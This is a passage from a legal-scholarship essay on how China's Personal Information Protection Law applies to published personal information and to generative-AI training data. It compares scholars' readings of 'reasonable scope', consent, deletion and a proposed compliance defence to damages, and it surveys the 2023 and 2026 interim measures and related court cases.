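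Ning Yuan (宁园, 2022), in *"个人信息已公开"作为合法处理事由的法理基础和规则适用*, reads the article narrowly. When people publish information voluntarily, Ning presumes that they consent to others using it, but only in ways that objectively serve the purpose of publication. A recruiter may contact someone who has posted a CV on a job site, but a company selling training courses may not. When the law compels publication, later use must serve the same interest that the compulsion serves. A website may repost the official list of people who have defied court judgments, but a lender may not use it to advertise loans. The user may profit as long as the use also advances the original purpose.

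Ning also counts information as published only if anyone can obtain it. A message in a family chat group does not qualify, but one in a shop's chat group may if anyone can join by registering.

Liu reads "reasonable scope" much more broadly, and the drafting history supports her. The first two drafts of the PIPL required use to match the purpose for which the information was published, and the third dropped that requirement. Liu takes this partly as a response to critics who said the original purpose was too hard to establish. She would weigh the interests much as European law does, but give more weight to the user of the information and the public, because open information has public value. On this view, a company may build a commercial database from official business registers even if the registers were never meant for that.

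Liu probably has the better account of what the legislature intended. The Expert Draft, at least in translation, is closer to Ning's view, since it ties the reasonable scope to the publication itself. Ning's test also protects the job-seeker better. Under a broad reading, each training company could call her until she told it to stop. But purposes can be hard to identify, as Liu's critics of the early drafts saw, because someone who posts a holiday photograph may have several purposes or none.

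They also differ on "major effect". Ning judges it by the risk, and so holds that publishing sensitive information never removes the need for consent to its use. Liu looks more at what the handler does with the information, such as scoring people in ways that affect their jobs or loans, and makes more allowance for search engines and users of government records.

Courts in Suzhou and Beijing reached opposite conclusions about the right to refuse in two similar lawsuits. In each, a company had copied published court judgments into its database, and a person named in them asked for their removal. Both courts agreed that the copying had been lawful before the request. The Suzhou court held that the company then had to remove the judgments, partly because they were seriously harming the man's job prospects. The Beijing court held that the company could keep them, because a right to removal would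 leave the courts with a monopoly on judicial data and weaken public scrutiny of the courts.

Liu sides with the Beijing court and would generally deny a right to refuse where the information comes from government publication or the news. In Liu's view, a person who objects should challenge the original publication. Ning asks first whether the reuse is necessary for the purpose of publication, and then whether the harm to the person outweighs that purpose. A wanted notice passes this test, because nobody can help find a suspect without knowing who he is. The judgment databases fail at the first step, because readers can scrutinise a court's reasoning without the parties' names. Ning therefore thinks the company should keep the judgment and remove the names.

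## Personal information in AI training data

Generative AI, software that produces text or images on request, learns from a training corpus of text, images and other data. Li Mingxuan (李铭轩, 2025) explains in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* that most of a large model's corpus is public web data, which developers gather by crawling pages and downloading open datasets. Discussing property rights in data, Li finds that there are too many rights holders for developers to license everything. Getting consent under privacy law would be even harder, because a web page with one owner may name dozens of people.

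Consent already worked badly when a company got personal information from third parties or wanted it for an unforeseen use, and AI training usually involves both. The developer may have only a person's username and no contact address. It also cannot say much about the purpose, because the same model may later draft letters, screen job applicants or write jokes.

The processing is also hard to undo. A company can delete a phone number from a customer file, but a trained model consists of billions of numerical settings, none of which holds the number as a separate entry. The model may still output the number. *Generative AI and Data Protection* describes experiments in which researchers extracted personal and sensitive information from language models, which can memorise training data. Retraining the model without the number is expensive and would have to be repeated for the next request.

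When information is technically hard to delete, Article 47 of the PIPL instead requires the handler to stop all processing except storage and security measures. This rule makes sense for an old backup, but applied literally to a model, it could mean shutting down the whole model because of one phone number.

### What Zhang proposed in 2024

In his 2024 article, Zhang holds that the law should support innovation and that AI providers must be able to get the personal information they need. He would therefore interpret the PIPL loosely, or make exceptions to it, at the "training end" (训练端), where the model learns. Courts and regulators could interpret the law more loosely without waiting for the legislature. A new exception to consent would need a law or an administrative regulation, because Article 13 does not let lower-ranking rules create one.

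Zhang would interpret the purpose for which information was published loosely enough to include AI training. Wang Wanqing (王婉清, 2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, cites him for distinguishing information people published themselves from information published because the law required it. Use of the first kind rests on presumed consent, and use of the second must match the purpose of publication. Ning started from the same two justifications but reached much narrower results, because the outcome depends on how generally one describes the purpose.

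Wang gives three reasons for the generous reading. People who post openly accept the foreseeable risks, machine learning is used to find statistical patterns in masses of data rather than facts about a particular poster, and a leak of something already public does not necessarily cause harm. These reasons are fairly persuasive for a forum answer about fixing a washing machine, although someone who wrote it in 2012 could hardly have foreseen that it would be used to train a chatbot.

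The argument is much weaker for compulsory publication. Wang concedes that training may depart from the original purpose, but would still treat the purposes as matching because general-purpose models serve many public goals. By that reasoning, almost any useful product would match almost any public purpose under the test.

The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 30 of the Expert Draft, which limited companies to a "reasonable scope" tied to the publication. A chatbot that gives repair advice arguably serves the same purpose as the washing-machine post. But a woman who describes her divorce in a support forum wants advice from the other members, and that purpose covers training only if it is described very abstractly, for example as "letting others learn from it".

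One way to reconcile the two texts is to apply the limit to the model's output as well. Her post could then help a model write about divorce in general, but the model could not reveal her divorce to someone who asked about her. This is an inference from comparing the texts, though it fits Zhang's decision to relax the rules only for training.

Zhang keeps consent as the legal basis for using unpublished information, but would make it easier to obtain by interpreting purpose limitation loosely and adjusting the rules on notice and consent. This resembles Article 34 of the Expert Draft, which allowed low-risk reuse of ordinary information until the person objected, although the connection is again an inference.

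The PIPL requires fresh consent when the purpose changes, so a developer that wants to avoid asking again has to argue that the original purpose already included training. The more generously a court accepts that argument, the closer it comes to approving the blanket clauses that Article 33 of the draft would have voided.

Zhang sets limits on the developer's discretion. He thinks rising technical barriers put individuals at a greater disadvantage, so the law must ensure they can still make claims, such as requests for deletion, even though the technology limits how a provider can respond. Providers must also take strict security measures and reduce the risk to personal information as far as possible. For example, Wang cites him on the need for providers to warn users who try to get other people's information out of a model, and to restrict malicious users. Regulators would lead enforcement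 of these rules.

### Forum posts, chat logs and faces

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot that can also generate images. The developer has posts from an open web forum, logs of its own users' chats, and photos of faces copied from public profile pages.

On Zhang's approach, the developer does not need to ask for consent to use what forum posters have published about themselves, because it can presume they consent. Article 32 of the Expert Draft would also excuse it from notifying them. Scholars disagree about whether the PIPL does the same, so it would be safer to at least make a public announcement of the kind Liu suggests. A poster can refuse under Article 27 of the PIPL. The developer could then drop her posts from the next corpus and stop the current model from giving out her details, but it probably could not remove every trace of her from that model.

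Information about other people in the posts is a bigger problem. If a woman writes about her neighbour's cancer, the neighbour has not published anything, so the developer has no basis for presuming his consent. Her disclosure may also have been unlawful. The developer would need his consent or another legal basis. It probably cannot find him to ask, so it should try to filter out posts like this before training.

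The chat logs are unpublished, so the developer needs its users' consent. It cannot rely on its contract with them, because the chatbot can answer questions without training on the conversations. Zhang's looser rules would probably let the developer give users one clear notice that it will train future models on their chats, without listing every later use of those models. Under a 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, providers should also give users a convenient way to turn off training on their inputs.

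A user who withdraws her consent can have her logs deleted and keep them out of future training. Under the PIPL, withdrawal does not undo processing that was lawful at the time, so the developer could keep the trained model. If she pasted a colleague's email into a chat, her consent did not cover the colleague.

Training on face photographs is harder to justify. If the developer extracts features that identify people, it is processing biometric information, so the PIPL's stricter rules for sensitive information apply. In Ning's view, the developer then needs consent even though the photographs were public. Wang would generally keep such data out of training even when it is public. If a specialised model in a field such as medicine needed it, Wang would require notice and separate consent.

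Zhang's 2019 slogan of strengthening protection for sensitive information also suggests that he would require consent here, but this is an inference, because the rule he drafted for published information made no exception for faces. If he would, the developer has to tell each person why it needs the photograph and how its use may affect them, and then get separate consent or leave the photograph out. Anyone whose picture it used without consent could demand deletion from the corpus, seek an order to stop the model reproducing their likeness, and claim damages for any loss.

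### Who pays when a compliant provider causes harm

Zhang's most contentious proposal concerns damages. Under Article 69 of the PIPL, if processing infringes a person's rights in her information and causes a loss, the handler must pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Zhang would let an AI provider defend itself on the ground that it had complied with the regulator's requirements (the administrative-compliance defence).

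Suppose one of the forum posters gave her address years ago when selling a bicycle. The chatbot now gives the address to a man who has been harassing her, and she spends 20,000 yuan on moving. The provider had filtered its corpus, tested the model and met every regulatory requirement. Without the defence, it would still have to persuade a court that it had not been careless. If compliance is enough to prove that, the provider pays nothing. She can sue the man, but if she cannot identify him or he has no money, she bears the whole loss.

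The effect of the defence depends largely on whether compliance settles the question of fault or is only evidence about it. If it is only evidence, the defence changes little, because a provider can already offer such evidence under Article 69. A court could still find fault if, for instance, the woman had warned the provider a week earlier and it had done nothing. American tort law generally treats compliance with a statute as evidence of care, but not as conclusive. If compliance settles the question, the earlier warning would matter only if the regulator's rules required the provider to act on it.

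In *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases*, Zhou, Meng and Li (2025) recommend that courts find the legal rule that applies before deciding how a technical standard relates to it. This approach fits better with treating compliance with a standard as evidence, since the law would decide the case rather than the standard.

There is still a reasonable case for the stronger defence. No known precaution guarantees that a large model will never reveal something it has memorised. A judge looking at a leak in hindsight can always find one more filter the provider might have used, so a presumption of fault could in practice become liability without fault. A regulator can set requirements in advance and apply them to everyone. The provider would still have to prove that it had met them, which is fair because the provider, not the injured person, has the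 records.

But the defence is hard to reconcile with the duty to reduce risks as far as possible. If the regulator's requirements include that duty, a provider that skipped an affordable filter has not complied and cannot use the defence. The defence then adds little to an ordinary argument about care. If the requirements omit that duty, the defence protects a provider that has not done something Zhang himself demands. It would also give providers little reason to do more than the regulator asks, even when they see a danger the rules don't cover.

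Cao distinguishes property rules from liability rules, which allow use without consent but require payment. Zhang's broad reading of publication also lets the developer use the woman's post without asking, but a conclusive defence would free the developer from paying her. Compulsory insurance or an industry compensation fund could cover her loss without treating the provider as careless, and would better suit a policy that encourages training in the public interest.

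The defence concerns fault, so it should not prevent a court from ordering the provider to stop giving out her address. Chinese tort law does not require fault for that kind of order.

Xu Wei (徐伟, 2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, would limit damages in another way. When a model generates infringing content, he regards the provider's fault as negligence and argues for modest damages, usually with none for mental distress. He would also exclude "downstream" losses that follow from the content. The woman's moving costs look like such a loss, so on Xu's view she might not recover them from the provider even if Zhang's defence failed. Xu instead suggests remedies such as sending a clarification to users who saw the content, but that would not help someone whose correct address has reached the wrong person.

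### Critics and alternatives

Huang Pei (黄锫, 2024), in *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制*, challenges a step that Zhang's treatment of published information depends on. He argues that generative AI can hardly stay within a "reasonable scope", whether one judges that scope by the purpose or the context of publication. Zhang can reply that a looser reading of the purpose solves the problem. Like Zhang, Huang wants the law to accommodate AI, but he would change the rule on published information. That is arguably more candid if the looser reading has to stretch the existing wording this far.

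Some scholars would rely more on controlling risk. Wan Meixiu (万美秀, 2024), in *生成式人工智能对个人信息保护的挑战与治理路径*, would replace strict informed consent with "weak consent" and limit processing according to its risk instead of its purpose. Ye Xiongbiao (叶雄彪, 2025), in *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护*, argues that existing theory and rules do not work well for generative AI, and that the state should use its coercive power to control how designers, developers and providers process data.

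Zhang agrees with Ye that public authorities should lead. He can add that a regulator also needs a rule for deciding whose information a developer may take, and that consent still provides one for private chats, where the provider can easily ask. Ye has a stronger point about remedies, which he wants to improve along with the rules on collection, use and storage. If people are to rely mainly on the regulator, they need remedies for when its requirements prove inadequate, and the compliance defence would take some of those away.

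Wang largely accepts Zhang's approach to published data but adds several limits, one of which protects the businesses that hold the data. In a case between Tencent and Beijing Lianyun Tianxia Technology, the court found that Tencent had a competitive interest in the mass of chat records on its WeChat platform, and that the way the defendant collected and used WeChat data was unfair competition. A developer may therefore have a basis under privacy law for using a forum post and still break competition law by scraping the forum. Wang recommends that developers who depend heavily on one platform get its data through licensed access or commercial agreements.

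Wang also wants developers to disclose where their training data came from and how they processed it. The public would get a general account, users whose data may be involved would get clearer notice, and regulators would get detailed source records. In July 2025, a WeChat user complained that the app's AI search had produced a "personal résumé" from articles mentioning the user's name. Tencent said that the feature used only public information. That answer does not help people decide whether to refuse, because they first need to know what information a company is using. Zhang could adopt Wang's disclosure rules without giving up anything important, and doing so would strengthen his promise to preserve individual rights.

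Zheng and Yuan (2026), in *A Normative Framework for Personal Information Utilization in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, share Zhang's support for innovation. They propose different levels of consent for different classes of information, which would deal with sensitive data more clearly than loosening the rules generally. They would also judge anonymity by a relative standard instead of an absolute one. Under that standard, a dataset with codes in place of names might count as anonymous for a developer that cannot link the codes to people, even if the forum that supplied the dataset can.

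This could matter more than the changes to consent, because the PIPL does not apply to anonymised information. A developer whose corpus fell outside the statute would not need a broad reading of publication. But ordinary writing often identifies people without naming them, as when a post mentions the only vet in a village. Zhang's approach has the advantage of keeping such information covered by the law, so the provider still owes security duties and the vet can still object.

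Zheng and Yuan's other proposals include reasonable rules on deletion, clearer rules on liability and damages, and disclosure through "model cards", documents that describe a model. Lin Tao (林韬, 2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, recommends "lenient entry, strict exit" (宽进严出), a phrase that also fits much of Zhang's scheme. The compliance defence weakens the "strict exit" part if it prevents people from recovering losses caused by a model's output.

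### The rules now in force

China's main rule on training data is Article 7 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services. In the English text published by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, it requires consent for personal information unless laws or administrative regulations provide another ground. Developers therefore still need a legal basis under the PIPL. Article 7 neither adopts nor rules out Zhang's broad reading of publication, and it creates no exception for training. The measures do not cover AI that a company uses only internally, according to XJTLU's *The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (2026), but the PIPL still applies.

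The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), in force since 15 July, set a stricter rule for some chat logs. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Under Article 16, a provider may not train models on users' sensitive interaction data without separate consent, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. So if a user tells an AI companion about her depression, a general notice that chats "improve the service" is not enough to let the provider train on that chat. Article 16 does not impose this requirement on ordinary chats, or on customer-service bots and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction, but the PIPL still applies to them.

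Article 16 requires consent for using unpublished information, as Zhang does, but leaves little room to loosen the rules for sensitive conversations. The measures come closer to his preference for having regulators take the lead. Providers must assess safety before launching a service and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and the assessment must cover how they handle training data. Regulators can order corrections and suspend services. Where no other law sets a penalty, however, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, and that applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. This is a weak deterrent for a large provider, and a reason not to rely on regulators alone. The measures do not include the compliance defence.

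Three national standards on generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover the security of services, training data, and data labelling, in which people or software tag examples for a model to learn from. The standards are recommended, not binding, so Zhang's defence would need to specify whether following them counts as meeting regulatory requirements. The regulator may soon add more detail. Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026) describes draft rules for large-scale handlers of personal information, with measures such as encryption, de-identification and access controls. Such requirements would make compliance easier to prove, but they would not settle who should pay for harm that occurs despite compliance.

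Chinese courts have dealt with training data mainly in areas other than personal information law. Xiaomeng Zhang, in *A Study on the Regulated Use of Training Data*, identifies four areas of dispute in representative recent cases: copyright, patents, economic interests in data, and data collections with competitive value.

The closest decision may be a 2024 case on voice rights, which Xu lists among the personality-rights cases involving AI. The Beijing Internet Court held that a company's copyright in a voice actor's recordings did not entitle it to let others make an AI version of her voice without her consent. The case concerned her right to her voice, not the PIPL's rules on published information, so it did not test Zhang's treatment of forum posts. It does support requiring consent when a developer uses recordings or photographs to reproduce a recognisable person.
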